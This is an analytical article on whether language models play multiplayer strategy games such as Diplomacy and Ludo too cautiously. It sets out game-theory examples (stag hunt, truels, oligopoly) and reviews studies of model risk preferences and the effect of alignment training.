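# Defensive and risk-averse play by language models in strategic games with several players, and whether it can be changed

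## Defensive play, risk aversion and what counts as a default

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play strategy games. A program called a harness describes the position in words, asks the model for its moves and passes them to the game. Some researchers report that a model left to itself plays too defensively, guarding what it has and passing up chances to grow. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) complained of "excessive defensive holding" in their early trials for *Democratizing Diplomacy*. Chan (2026), in *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, called this habit the "turtle tendency" and described it as an innate bias toward holding position. The model in that study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ordered its units to stay where they were a little under half the time.

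To show that language models play too defensively, researchers have to compare the models' moves with a standard of good play, not just count the cautious ones. Calling the habit innate also requires evidence that it persists when the prompt, software and game change.

### Turtling

Players of strategy games call heavy defence with little or no attack "turtling". A turtling player builds walls and towers, or masses armies in one territory, and leaves others to take the risk of attacking. Spending on defence slows the player's growth, while a rival takes the rest of the map and eventually has enough income to build an army that the walls cannot stop.

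Defensive play can be a way to win when a game has more than two players. In Risk, a board game of world conquest, nobody wants to weaken their own armies by attacking a well-defended neighbour while the other players stay out of the fight. A defensive player, or "turtle", may therefore be left alone to build up armies and then defeat the others one at a time.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Much of the evidence about language models comes from Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer released in 1959. Seven players each command one European power just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players negotiate before each set of moves, but their promises are not binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. There are no dice, and every unit has the same strength.

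A unit can hold (stay where it is), move to a neighbouring space, or support another unit's hold or move. An attack by one unit against one holding unit fails. If a second unit supports the attack, it succeeds by two against one and drives the defender out, unless the defender also has support. An attack on a supporting unit normally cancels its support. An attacker therefore has to outnumber the defender, often with a partner's help, while a lone defender can stop a lone attacker by holding.

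Twelve of the centres start neutral, and players usually take them within the first few moves. After that, a player can gain a centre only by taking it from another player. Holding a unit in place may leave a free centre to a neighbour in the opening, but may be the only useful order for that unit later, on a crowded board. The hold rate, the share of all orders that are holds, counts both cases the same way. It also misses some defensive play, because supporting a neighbouring unit's hold is just as defensive.

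### Risk aversion

A risk-averse player prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average, and sometimes to one with a higher average. Economists usually express this with a utility function, which turns an amount of money into the value that the player puts on it. Suppose a player's utility is the square root of the money. An even chance of 0 or 100 then has an expected utility of 5, the average of 0 and 10, which is also the utility of a sure 25. The player therefore prefers any sure amount above 25 to the gamble, even though the gamble averages 50. A risk-neutral player, whose utility rises in a straight line with the money, would need a sure amount above 50 to prefer it to the gamble.

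The example works because everyone knows the odds. Diplomacy has no known odds, because the uncertainty is about which orders six other people or programs will write. An observer who sees a unit hold does not know what odds the player had in mind, and so cannot infer from the order how risk-averse the player is.

### Four sources of the same cautious move

A player with three centres might have to choose between holding, which keeps all three, and sending a unit forward. Advancing brings the total to four if the neighbour keeps the peace, but drops it to two if the neighbour attacks the space left empty. A risk-neutral player should advance whenever the chance of peace is above 50 per cent. With the square-root utility from the money example applied to centres, the threshold rises only to about 54 per cent, so when stakes are this small, even marked risk aversion changes few orders. Beliefs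 about the neighbour change many more orders, since even a risk-neutral player will hold if they put the chance of peace at 40 per cent. Frequent holding may therefore reflect pessimism about the neighbours rather than risk aversion.

A model that plays badly can also look cautious. The clearest demonstration is in *Legal Is Not Good* (Lucca, 2026), for which Lucca wrote a new two-player game of expansion and conquest so that no model could have met it in training. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, chose their moves from a numbered list of legal ones. They averaged 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn, against 2.8 for an opponent that chose at random, and they left units at home and money unspent. In 50 games each against that opponent, they won 10 and 2 per cent. Because "end turn" always came last in the list, Lucca tested whether the order of the options was to blame by running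 two small models locally and shuffling the list at every decision. Their win rates did not change by more than chance could explain, and they ended their turns more readily than before. With the list in its usual order, one of them, Qwen 7B, had been about as active as the random player but still did not beat it. The study included no frontier model and no game with more than two players, so it leaves open how often weak play looks like caution in large models.

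The harness can make this confusion worse. When Lucca let the hosted models answer in free text, 98 per cent of their replies were malformed or illegal, and the referee treated each one as the end of the turn. The Diplomacy harness of Duffy and colleagues prompts the model again after a failed or invalid reply and enters a hold if the retries fail. A model that cannot write a valid order is therefore recorded as having chosen to hold. Duffy and colleagues also found that weaker models hold more than stronger ones, as one would expect if the hold rate partly measures skill.

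Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, offer a way to estimate skill separately. They had 22 language models play 13 games, each requiring a single decision, and fitted a statistical model of imperfect players to the choices. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(λU), where U is the payoff the player expects from it and λ is the precision of the choice. A player with λ = 0 picks at random, and a higher λ makes the best action more likely. Precision is the product γ·k, where k is the number of steps the player works through in predicting what the other player will do, and γ measures how much the setting makes the choice clearer or less clear. The method can distinguish shallow reasoning from a confusing game. However, it has no term for risk aversion because it treats the printed payoffs as the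 player's utilities, so a risk-averse model that reasons well could look like one that reasons badly.

Finally, a player may move cautiously because it has correctly judged that its position is weak. Chan analysed the orders of Han, a state on a map of ancient China. Han starts with two centres while the largest state has four, and the summary of the players' personas lists its disadvantage as "Smallest, weakest". A good player might also hold often as Han. Without a strong player's choices in the same positions for comparison, Han's hold rate cannot show whether its play was timid or prudent.

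A stalled position also doesn't prove that a player is timid. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a Diplomacy game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 stayed at five centres for 13 phases in a row, under a plan labelled "defend". Yet in one of those phases it attacked in two directions, failed in both, and lost a centre on the following turn. This was a single game, which the authors chose to highlight their own agent's strengths by contrast. They also praise that agent for switching to defence once it had expanded.

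### Caution depends on the goal

A player late in the game may have to choose between defending, which guarantees survival with three centres, and attacking, which wins one time in ten and otherwise loses everything. If only wins count, the player should attack, because defending can't win. If survival counts, the player should defend, because survival is then certain instead of a one-in-ten chance. A player who counts centres should also defend, since a certain three is better than an average of 1.8 (a tenth of the 18 that come with a win). None of these players is risk-averse, because each maximises the average of what they are counting.

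Actual scoring rules can reward waiting quite heavily. Duffy and colleagues score a model by adding the last year it reaches alive, the centres it then holds and, for a winner, the years remaining. Their benchmark games stop in 1925. If years are counted from 1900, which fits their published scores of roughly 30 to 40 points, a player who waits with three centres finishes with 25 + 3 = 28 points. If an attack ends either in victory in 1915 with 18 centres (25 + 18 + 10 = 53 points) or in elimination in 1910 (10 points), a one-in-ten chance of winning gives an average of 14.3 points, about half the score from waiting. Attacking has the higher average only when the chance of winning is above 42 per cent. Yet the instructions for writing orders in the same harness read: "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." A model that took them literally would attack in this position at almost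 any odds, while one that played for the score would usually wait.

Changing the rules of Diplomacy can make disarmament the right policy. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) designed a variant in which players earn points each winter equal to their centres minus their units, the game ends after a fixed number of years, and nobody wins outright. A player with five centres earns three points with two units and none with five. The researchers proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, mutual disarmament can be an equilibrium, in which no player gains by rearming alone because the others would punish it. Language models took fewer centres from one another under these rules than in standard Diplomacy.

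Chan cites this work to support the view that models trained with human feedback (a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer) are biased towards passivity. But peaceful play is weak evidence of such a bias when the rules reward peace. Mukobi and colleagues also found that most of their agents were highly exploitable, which suggests that they defended themselves too little.

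### What "innate" can mean for a trained model

A language model's default behaviour is how it plays when nobody asks for a particular style. This behaviour depends on the supposedly neutral prompt and the game software as well as on training, because a model produces moves only in response to some text, delivered through some software. A disposition can be called "innate" in a modest sense if training has left it in the model's weights and it persists across different prompts and software. To show that a disposition is innate in this sense, an experimenter has to vary both.

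The "neutral" prompts in this field are seldom neutral. The comparison condition in Chan's experiment uses Han's prompt, whose first question is about the greatest threat to the player's survival that round. Chan concedes that this condition is itself a strategic scaffold, not an unprompted baseline. The standard prompt that Duffy and colleagues print instead contains instructions to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. When they used stronger wording, one small model's hold rate fell by more than half. Many models still hold often under such instructions, which suggests a stubborn habit, though some of these holds may be invalid orders that the harness converted.

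The language of the prompt also affects how models play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested models in several languages on a choice between cooperating and defecting, with identical rules and payoffs. Models were most likely to follow a strategy of always defecting when they played in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, and they cooperated more in French and Chinese. The ranking of the languages was much the same across models, and the paper concludes that language made more difference than the choice of model. These games measure cooperation rather than caution, but a cautious tendency seen only in English prompts may likewise be due as much to the language as to the model.

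Tests also need to vary the positions and opponents. Duffy and colleagues describe two games played by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. It threatened and then invaded its neighbour when it played France against a weaker model. When it played Turkey against o3, a stronger model from OpenAI, it gave up Constantinople on request, although it could have defended the city. Two games prove little about Kimi-K2, but anyone who had seen only the second would have called the model timid. All seven players in Chan's games were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and the paper acknowledges that the turtle tendency may be peculiar to Claude.

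A habit that persisted through all of this would still have to be compared with good play before it could be called excessive, and human convention may be a poor guide to good play. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, a program Meta AI built for *Gunboat* Diplomacy (the version without messages), repeatedly chose strategies that experienced players avoid. In one game, as Italy, it moved early into an Austrian home centre, which Gunboat players would often take as an act of war, and it finished in an extremely strong position. If experienced humans hold back too much, a model that imitates them will too, and comparing its hold rate with theirs would not reveal the problem.

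Whether a default can be changed is a separate question from where it came from. The two main tools researchers use to try to change one are persona prompts and activation steering. A persona prompt tells the model to play a character, role or trait, such as an aggressive commander. Activation steering leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a chosen vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it generates each word.

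## What game theory says about caution among several players

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. At least for games small enough to solve, it provides a standard for judging whether cautious moves are good play, which counting them does not. In several of these games, holding back is the right move even for a player who isn't averse to risk.

### The stag hunt

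Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt stag or hare. A stag takes two people to catch. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

Suppose a hunter believes the partner will join the stag hunt with probability p. Hunting stag then yields 4p on average, while hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is the better choice for a risk-neutral hunter only if p is above 3/4. If the hunter puts the probability at 70 per cent, hare is better, since 2.8 is less than 3. The hunter's caution comes only from this belief about the partner, not from an aversion to risk.

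Both hunting stag and both taking hare are Nash equilibria, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between such equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because both hunters do better in it. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a two-player game like this one means that the product of the players' losses from switching alone is larger. Each hunter would lose 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium alone and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium alone, so the products are 1 and 9. A hunter who has no idea what the partner will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, would also pick hare, for an expected payoff of 3 instead of 2.

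More players make the cautious choice easier to justify. Suppose it takes all three hunters to catch the stag, and each of the others turns up independently with probability p. Hunting the stag is then the better choice only if p² exceeds 3/4, which means p must be above about 87 per cent. With seven hunters, the threshold is about 95 per cent. Adding a third hunter raises the threshold as much as giving a hunter in the two-player game a marked dislike of risk, represented by the square-root utility used earlier. A model can therefore cooperate with one partner and hold back with six without any change in its attitude to risk.

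An experimenter can separate the two causes by asking the player, before it moves, how likely the partner is to join. Taking the hare is a good choice for a player who puts that chance at 50 per cent, but a player who puts it at 95 per cent and still takes the hare is either very risk-averse or not acting on its own forecast.

### A duel among three

Caution can also help a player whose beliefs about the others are exactly right. The standard example is the truel, a duel with three contestants. In Carter's (1997) version, Red hits one time in three, Black hits two times in three, and Blue never misses. They take turns firing in that order, with unlimited ammunition, until only one is left.

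Suppose Red misses on purpose. Black has to fire at Blue, because Blue would otherwise shoot Black, the more dangerous opponent, next. If Black hits, Red and Black fight a duel in which Red fires first. Call Red's chance of winning it r. Red wins at once with probability 1/3. If Red misses (2/3) and Black misses too (1/3), the duel starts again. So r = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)r, which gives r = 3/7. If Black misses Blue, Blue kills Black, and Red gets only one shot at Blue, who never misses. Red's overall chance is (2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63, or about 40 per cent.

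If Red fires at Blue and misses, Red's chance of survival is the same 25/63. If Red hits, Blue is out but Black gets the first shot in the duel, which leaves Red only a 1/7 chance, so Red is better off missing. Red hits one time in three, so its overall chance of survival is (1/3)(1/7) + (2/3)(25/63) = 59/189, or about 31 per cent.

| Red's first shot | Red survives | Black survives | Blue survives |
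|---|---|---|---|
| At Blue | 59/189 (31%) | 102/189 (54%) | 28/189 (15%) |
| At Black | 50/189 (26%) | 48/189 (25%) | 91/189 (48%) |
| Deliberate miss | 25/63 (40%) | 24/63 (38%) | 14/63 (22%) |

A worked example for SWI-Prolog, software for logic programming, gives the same chances for Red when Red fires at Blue or at Black.

Holding fire is therefore Red's best move because it maximises Red's chance of winning, and Red needs no dislike of risk to choose it. If Red misses on purpose instead of firing at Blue, while Black and Blue keep to the same plans, Red's chance rises from 31 to 40 per cent and Black's falls from 54 to 38. The switch affects Black more than Red, so an experimenter who altered Red's play and measured only Red's results would miss the largest effect.

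These results assume that every player knows how well the others shoot, wants to be the sole survivor, and makes no deals. If the players only wanted to stay alive, all three could fire into the air forever.

The firing order matters too. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* describes a version in which chance decides who shoots next. The weakest player then does better to fire at the strongest than to hold fire, which reverses the earlier advice. With Carter's hit rates, Red wins 29.2 per cent of the time by firing at Blue and 28.3 per cent by always holding fire. Holding fire has a larger effect on the other players, in the same direction as before. It raises Blue's chance of winning from 37.5 to 45 per cent and lowers Black's from 33 to 27 per cent.

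Under a fixed order, the weakest player sometimes does better by firing at the strongest, so Ferguson also goes too far in writing that the weakest always fires into the ground until only two are left. If Red hits one time in ten and Black one time in five, with Blue still perfect, Red survives 16.5 per cent of the time by firing at Blue and 15.1 per cent by holding fire, because Black is now too poor a shot to be left to deal with Blue alone. Xu (2012), in *Game of the truel*, examines when the worst shot should fire into the air. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, stress that survival depends on the shooting order and the choice of target as well as on marksmanship.

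Being the weakest player can be an advantage. Ferguson describes a truel with random turns in which the players first choose their own accuracy, one after another. The first player does best to choose 50 per cent, the second then chooses 100, and the last chooses slightly under 50. The last player wins about 5 times in 12, more often than either rival, because the other two shoot at each other first.

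In strategy games, unlike in the truel, conquest makes the winner stronger. A Diplomacy player who takes a neighbour's supply centres can build more units, whereas Black shoots no better after killing Blue. The truel can be changed to imitate this by letting a player who eliminates a better shot take over that player's accuracy. If Red holds fire, Red's chance of winning is now 1/3, because whoever survives the next exchange will be a perfect shot and Red gets one attempt at them. If Red fires at Blue and hits, Red becomes a perfect shot but has to survive Black's next bullet, and the chance of that is also 1/3. Holding fire therefore no longer gives Red an advantage.

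Red's choice still affects the others' chances of winning. If Red holds instead of firing at Blue, Black's chance falls from 52 to 44 per cent and Blue's rises from 15 to 22 per cent. Red's position is similar to that of a kingmaker, the board game term for a player who cannot win but can determine who does. Red can still win, but neither move makes that more likely than the other. If a weak state in a seven-player game were in Red's position, a prompt that changed its play could change everyone else's results without changing its own.

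### How rivals respond to restraint

Black and Blue never had to reconsider their plans when Red held fire. In a longer game, rivals can adjust when they see a player hold back. Economists distinguish two cases, using terms from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper on competing firms that became a journal article in 1985. Actions are strategic complements if more aggression by one player makes aggression more worthwhile for the others, and strategic substitutes if it makes aggression less worthwhile. If u is a player's payoff, a its own level of aggression and b a rival's, the actions are complements when ∂²u/∂a∂b is positive and substitutes when it is negative.

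Two firms choosing how much to produce are a simple example of substitutes. Suppose the market price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. Each firm's best output is half of what is left after subtracting the other's output from 12, so in equilibrium both make 4 units and earn 16. If one firm commits to making only 3, the other's best reply is to expand to 4.5. The restrained firm's profit falls to 13.5 and its rival's rises to 20.25.

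Price competition often works the other way. Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus the other's price. In equilibrium, both charge 4 and earn 32. Cutting the price is the aggressive move here, so a firm that raises its price to 4.4 is showing restraint. The rival's best reply is to raise its own price to 4.1. The first firm then earns about 32.1 and the rival about 33.6, so both gain, but the rival gains more.

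According to *Multimarket Oligopoly*, whether an aggressive move in one market helps or hurts a firm strategically in another depends partly on whether the firms face strategic substitutes or strategic complements. The paper also finds that firms facing strategic complements will deliberately underinvest in fixed costs. Earlier work had stressed the opposite tactic of building excess capacity to deter new competitors.

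A game like Diplomacy contains both cases. Neutral centres in the opening resemble the output example, since a neighbour can take a centre that one player leaves alone. Armies on a shared border can be complements, because if one side withdraws, the other needs a garrison less and can withdraw too. But the other side may attack instead, since an undefended border is easier to attack. Disarmament wasn't guaranteed in Mukobi and colleagues' variant either, as it depended on the threat of punishment.

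The distinction matters for interpreting an experiment that makes one player more cautious. If its neighbours then expand, they may be taking what it has left them, as good players would. If they become more cautious, they may be reciprocating its restraint without having adopted its attitude to risk. As the truel shows, their results can also change even if they don't respond.

### Strategic risk aversion

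Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, propose training agents to be averse to uncertainty about what the other players will do, as opposed to uncertainty about chance events. They claim that such agents free-ride less, leaving less of the work to their partners, and cooperate better with partners they have never met.

The definition imagines an adversary who can change the partners' behaviour for the worse but pays a price for straying from what they really do. If x is the player's own strategy and y the partners' actual strategy, the player maximises

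min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, y) ].

Here U is the player's average payoff, p is the behaviour the adversary substitutes for y, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p departs from y. The number τ sets how risk-averse the player is. When τ is close to zero, the penalty for departing from y is so large that the player maximises its average payoff, but as τ grows very large the penalty almost disappears and the player prepares for the worst its partners could do. Qu and colleagues also assume that players make mistakes, choosing better actions more often but not always.

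In the stag hunt, a risk-averse hunter (τ = 1) who thinks the partner is 90 per cent likely to join values hunting stag at about 2.15, while a risk-neutral hunter values it at 3.6. The risk-averse hunter therefore takes the hare, which is worth 3, and would hunt stag only if the partner were at least 97 per cent likely to join, compared with 75 per cent for the risk-neutral hunter.

Qu and colleagues prove that such an objective promotes cooperation in one family of games, in which players share a reward that depends on the sum of their efforts and each player's effort lowers its own payoff. In their example, two robots push an object towards a target. They share a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall in force, and each receives a further penalty for the force it uses. Risk-neutral robots each supply a third of the force needed, although both would be better off if each supplied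 two-fifths. A strategically risk-averse robot pushes harder in case its partner does too little. Within the range where the equilibrium exists, the shared reward rises with τ. Each robot's own payoff rises at first, then falls once the penalty for extra effort outweighs the gain in shared reward.

The other main theorem limits free-riding, measured as the gap between the two players' effort costs, in symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions. If risk aversion, τ, is greater than C/δ², where C is a constant that depends on the game and on how error-prone the players are, no equilibrium has a gap larger than δ. Halving δ quadruples this threshold. In the example, both players receive 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing costs 0.4. Without risk aversion, there are two equilibria in which one player makes most of the effort and one in which they share it equally.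 Beyond a certain level of risk aversion, only the equal equilibrium remains.

Equal effort can also mean that nobody makes any. The stag hunt fits the theorem's conditions if the shared reward is 7 when both hunt stag and 3 otherwise, and the effort of hunting stag subtracts 3 from a hunter's payoff. Strong strategic risk aversion leads both hunters to take hare. Their efforts are then equal, so there is no free-riding by the theorem's measure, but they lose the stag. They give up on it because neither can catch it alone. The robots respond to the risk of being let down by working more, since one robot can make up for a lazy partner by pushing harder.

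Qu and colleagues train agents to be strategically risk-averse by pairing each one with an adversary that plays the partner's part and is penalised for departing from the real partner's behaviour. They compared this method with a standard one, independent proximal policy optimisation, in which each agent learns to raise its own reward. In a small kitchen game, two agents shared rewards for fetching onions and putting them in a pot, but each was penalised for its own movements. Standard training always produced pairs in which one agent worked and the other stayed idle. When the researchers matched two idle agents from different pairs, they got little done. With strategic risk aversion, both agents worked, received more reward, and did about as well with new partners as with the ones they had trained with.

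In Tag, where two chasers try to catch a runner, the risk-averse agents scored slightly lower than the others with their training partners but held up much better with unfamiliar partners and against an unfamiliar runner. Qu and colleagues also tried the method on small language models from Alibaba's Qwen family (0.5 to 4 billion parameters), which discussed school mathematics problems in pairs. In the pairing that gained most, the share of problems that both models answered correctly rose from 71 to 85 per cent. The other five pairings improved by 3 to 8 per cent relative to standard training. The researchers present the language-model test as a proof of concept, and the models in it had no conflicting interests.

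These results do not establish that strategic risk aversion helps in a competitive game. The theorems assume a shared reward, and even in Tag the researchers trained the chasers against a fixed runner "to keep the game collaborative". Players in Diplomacy share some tasks, such as stopping a leader, but an ally who helps with that may later invade.

In the earlier example, a player with three centres must hold or advance. With τ = 1 and payoffs counted in centres, the same formula raises the chance of peace needed for advancing from 50 to 73 per cent, so the player holds in many positions where advancing has the higher average payoff. Whether that caution loses the player centres in the long run depends on the neighbours, who may leave the border quiet or use the time to expand elsewhere.

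## Gambles, Ludo and poker

In a lottery or a dice game, the odds are known, so an observer can calculate how much a cautious choice lowers the average gain. In poker, some cards are hidden, but the chance of each deal is also known. These tests can therefore come closer than Diplomacy to showing whether a model gives up average gains for safety.

### Estimating a risk preference

Experimenters often offer a gamble next to a list of sure amounts and look for the turning point, the amount at which the player switches between the two. Suppose the gamble is an even chance of $0 or $100. A player who takes any sure amount above $25 but gambles rather than take less has a turning point of $25. If the player's utility has the form x^a, a turning point of c dollars gives the exponent a = log(0.5) / log(c/100). A turning point of $25 gives a = 0.5, the square-root utility used earlier, while $40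 gives about 0.76 and $50 gives 1, which is risk neutrality.

However, a single turning point cannot distinguish dislike of risk from misjudged odds. A risk-neutral player who mistakes a 50 per cent chance for a 40 per cent one will also switch at $40, so experimenters need several lists with different odds. The prompt also affects what a list measures. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) uses a list of this kind, but its prompt gives the model a persona and an instruction to infer the attitude to risk from that persona. The answers therefore show how the model plays a role, which may have little to do with its default behaviour.

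### The St. Petersburg game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play a game from an old puzzle in probability theory. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the average prize (a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, and so on), so the average is infinite. People nevertheless offer small sums, as a risk-averse player should. A player with the square-root utility would value the game at $5.83.

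Most of the models offered little too. At temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, 25 of the 28 made finite bids, with a median of $20. At temperature 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10. The prompt asked for a bare number and gave "10, 20, 100" as examples. A template that left out the examples and asked for the expected value first produced similar medians, $10 at temperature 0 and $20 at temperature 0.7, so the examples don't seem to explain the low bids.

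Huang and colleagues then capped the game at 20 tosses, with a prize of about $1 million if heads never came up, which makes the average prize exactly $21. However the coin lands, the original game pays at least as much as the capped one, so nobody who prefers more money to less should offer more for the capped version. With the square-root utility, the cap lowers the game's value by less than a cent. Yet the researchers classed 25 of the models at temperature 0, and 26 at 0.7, as tracking the calculated value, meaning they bid exactly $21 or gave an impossible answer such as infinity. About half the models had offered $10 or less for the original game at temperature 0.7, so at least 11 of them must have offered more for the capped game.

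No degree of risk aversion explains that pattern. A simpler explanation is that these models calculate the expected value when it is finite and otherwise name a conventional small sum. The choice of models may exaggerate this habit, because the researchers dropped any model that could not work out the game's expected value in preliminary trials.

When the researchers gave the models $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price, about half bid $100 a play, the most they could afford. At that price, a player would spend all $10,000 and usually get back less than $2,000. So the caution the models appeared to show in the single game disappeared when the prompt gave them a budget to aim at.

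Changing the wording of the prompt altered some bids but left many unchanged. At temperature 0, asking models for the expected value before their bid raised the number that bid the full $100 from 15 to 22. Adding "Imagine you are a human" lowered the bid in 32 of 140 comparisons, raised it in 22 and left it unchanged in 86. The researchers also told each model that it was a farm produce grader, a nurse or a computer manager, jobs whose average wages in Washington range from about $37,000 to $235,000. Only four to six models, depending on the temperature, raised their bids steadily with income.

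The study provides little evidence about reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, because Huang and colleagues switched these off for most models. The exceptions were o3 and xAI's Grok-4, which ran at medium effort. In their one-decision games, Jia and colleagues tested prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, which helped models that reasoned poorly and sometimes distracted those that already reasoned well. That result concerns depth of reasoning, which can increase without changing a model's attitude to risk.

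*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) makes a more favourable case, at least for some models. It compares people and models on three tasks, and separates how risky the player believes a situation to be from what the player then does. The same separation is needed in the stag hunt.

### Alignment training

Chan explained the turtle tendency as passivity caused by training with human feedback. The best-known evidence linking such training to risk aversion is fairly old. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) tested 30 models available in late 2023, then trained one of them further to see what changed.

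They asked each model 180 times whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, shuffling the order of the options. They also asked it 100 times how much of $10 it would put into an asset that had an even chance of doubling the investment or losing it all. Average investments ranged from $0.71, for Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model, to the full $10. Models that called themselves risk-loving invested more. The ranking of models by investment was fairly stable when the researchers multiplied the stakes by 10 or 50. Ranks at $10 accounted for a little over half the variation in ranks at the higher stakes.

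The training experiment used a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and about 180 question-and-answer pairs illustrating harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. A typical pair contrasts a refusal to explain bomb-making with an answer that gives instructions. Three-quarters of the pairs were for training and the rest for checking the result. Before training, the model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. After training on all three values, 98 per cent of its answers were risk-averse. It also invested less and favoured Treasury notes over a share index fund, and telling it to be risk-loving did not easily undo the change.

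The gamble cannot distinguish mild risk aversion from severe risk aversion. Each dollar invested returns $2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1, so even a slightly risk-averse player should invest nothing. A risk-neutral player has no reason to prefer any amount, and a model that declines the gamble loses nothing on average.

The shift from shares to Treasury notes is stronger evidence of excessive caution, because shares have usually returned more over long periods. A test on company earnings calls is harder to interpret. The model had to score how much each firm would invest, and its average score dropped from 0.124 to 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues call this excessive caution, but the new scores also failed to predict what the firms did, so the model may have lost the ability to tell one firm from another. None of the comparison models had been trained on a similar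 amount of neutral text, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the values and how much would have followed from a small amount of extra training on any text.

Newer but weaker evidence points the same way. Huang and colleagues compared three pairs of Qwen models, each pairing what they treat as a base model with a version tuned to follow instructions. At temperature 0, the tuned model bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons and more in 5. At 0.7, it bid less in 20 and more in 10. Some of the drop clearly comes from more sensible bidding, because the untuned models more often gave extreme answers, such as an infinite bid or their entire wealth. Only two of the three untuned models are labeled "Base" in the study's list, so the third pair may not be a clean comparison.

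Neither study compared models before and after training in a strategy game. The results therefore don't show that alignment training makes a model hold its units in Diplomacy, even if it makes the model choose risky lotteries less often.

### Ludo

Ludo is played against opponents, with dice whose odds are known. Each player has four pieces, which start in a base and can leave it only on a roll of six. A six also earns another roll. The pieces travel round a shared track of 52 squares and then up a private path to the finish. Landing on an opponent's piece sends it back to base, except on marked safe squares. The first player to bring all four pieces to the finish wins.

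*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tests six models on 480 fixed Ludo positions in 12 categories, most of which offer a particular choice, such as capturing a piece or reaching a safe square. None of the models was a frontier system by 2026. The paper compares their choices with those of a search program that uses expectiminimax, a method for games with dice. For each possible move, the program averages over the six rolls that could follow, assuming that the opponent answers each roll with the reply that hurts the program most. It then picks the move with the best average.

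Suppose, for example, that you roll a two in a two-player game. You could use it to capture an enemy piece that has travelled 20 squares. Or you could move another of your pieces, which has travelled 30 squares and is four squares ahead of an enemy piece, to a safe square. The program searches one reply ahead and scores the result with fixed weights: 0.0025 for each square of progress, 0.05 for keeping a piece out of base, 0.01 for each piece on a safe square and 0.20 for each finished piece. The opponent's losses count in your favour.

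The safe move gains 0.01. The capture gains 0.10, half for the 20 squares the enemy loses and half for sending the piece to base. But it leaves your other piece exposed to a roll of four, which has a one in six chance. Losing that piece would lose you 0.125, made up of 0.075 in progress and 0.05 for the return to base. The capture is therefore worth 0.10 − 0.125/6, or about 0.079, apart from what the two moves have in common. It would still be better than the safe move even if four of the six rolls hit your exposed piece.

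In games with three or four players, the program assumes that each player maximises its own score. The program is a decent but fallible standard. The researchers set its weights by hand, and it won 59 per cent of 200 games against a simple program that captures whenever it can.

Each of the six models chose the same piece as the search program in only 40 to 46 per cent of positions. Jain and Kumar sort the models into two main types. "Finishers" bring pieces home but neglect to bring new ones out, while "builders" bring pieces out but pass up chances to finish them. Llama 4 Scout fits neither type well, and they describe it as capture-oriented. The table shows how often each player made the choice in each column heading, as a percentage of valid answers.

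| Player | Archetype | New piece on a six | Finish over capture | Safe square over capture | Safe square, no capture available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Finisher | 5 | 88 | 34 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Finisher | 60 | 100 | 39 | 47 |
| Qwen-Plus | Finisher | 30 | 80 | 57 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Builder | 88 | 0 | 90 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Builder | 82 | 0 | 66 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Capture-oriented | 70 | 5 | 71 | 5 |
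| Search program | | 100 | 100 | 3 | 88 |
| Random player | | 78 | 53 | 38 | 53 |

The labels can be checked against a random player, which brings out a new piece 78 per cent of the time because several pieces in base are often available. With only 40 positions in each category, Gemma's 82 per cent is no different from chance, and even DeepSeek's 88 per cent is not far above it. The finishers, especially Haiku, fall much more clearly below the random player's rate.

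Neither archetype is consistently cautious. DeepSeek-Chat looks cautious when it can capture, because it takes the safe square nine times in ten, which the search program almost never does. When there is nothing to capture, it takes a safe square only 12 per cent of the time, far less often than a random player. Haiku does the opposite. The ranking of the six models by caution is nearly reversed between the two situations. A preference for certain piece numbers could cause these reversals, and shuffling the numbers would test for it, as Lucca did with the list of moves.

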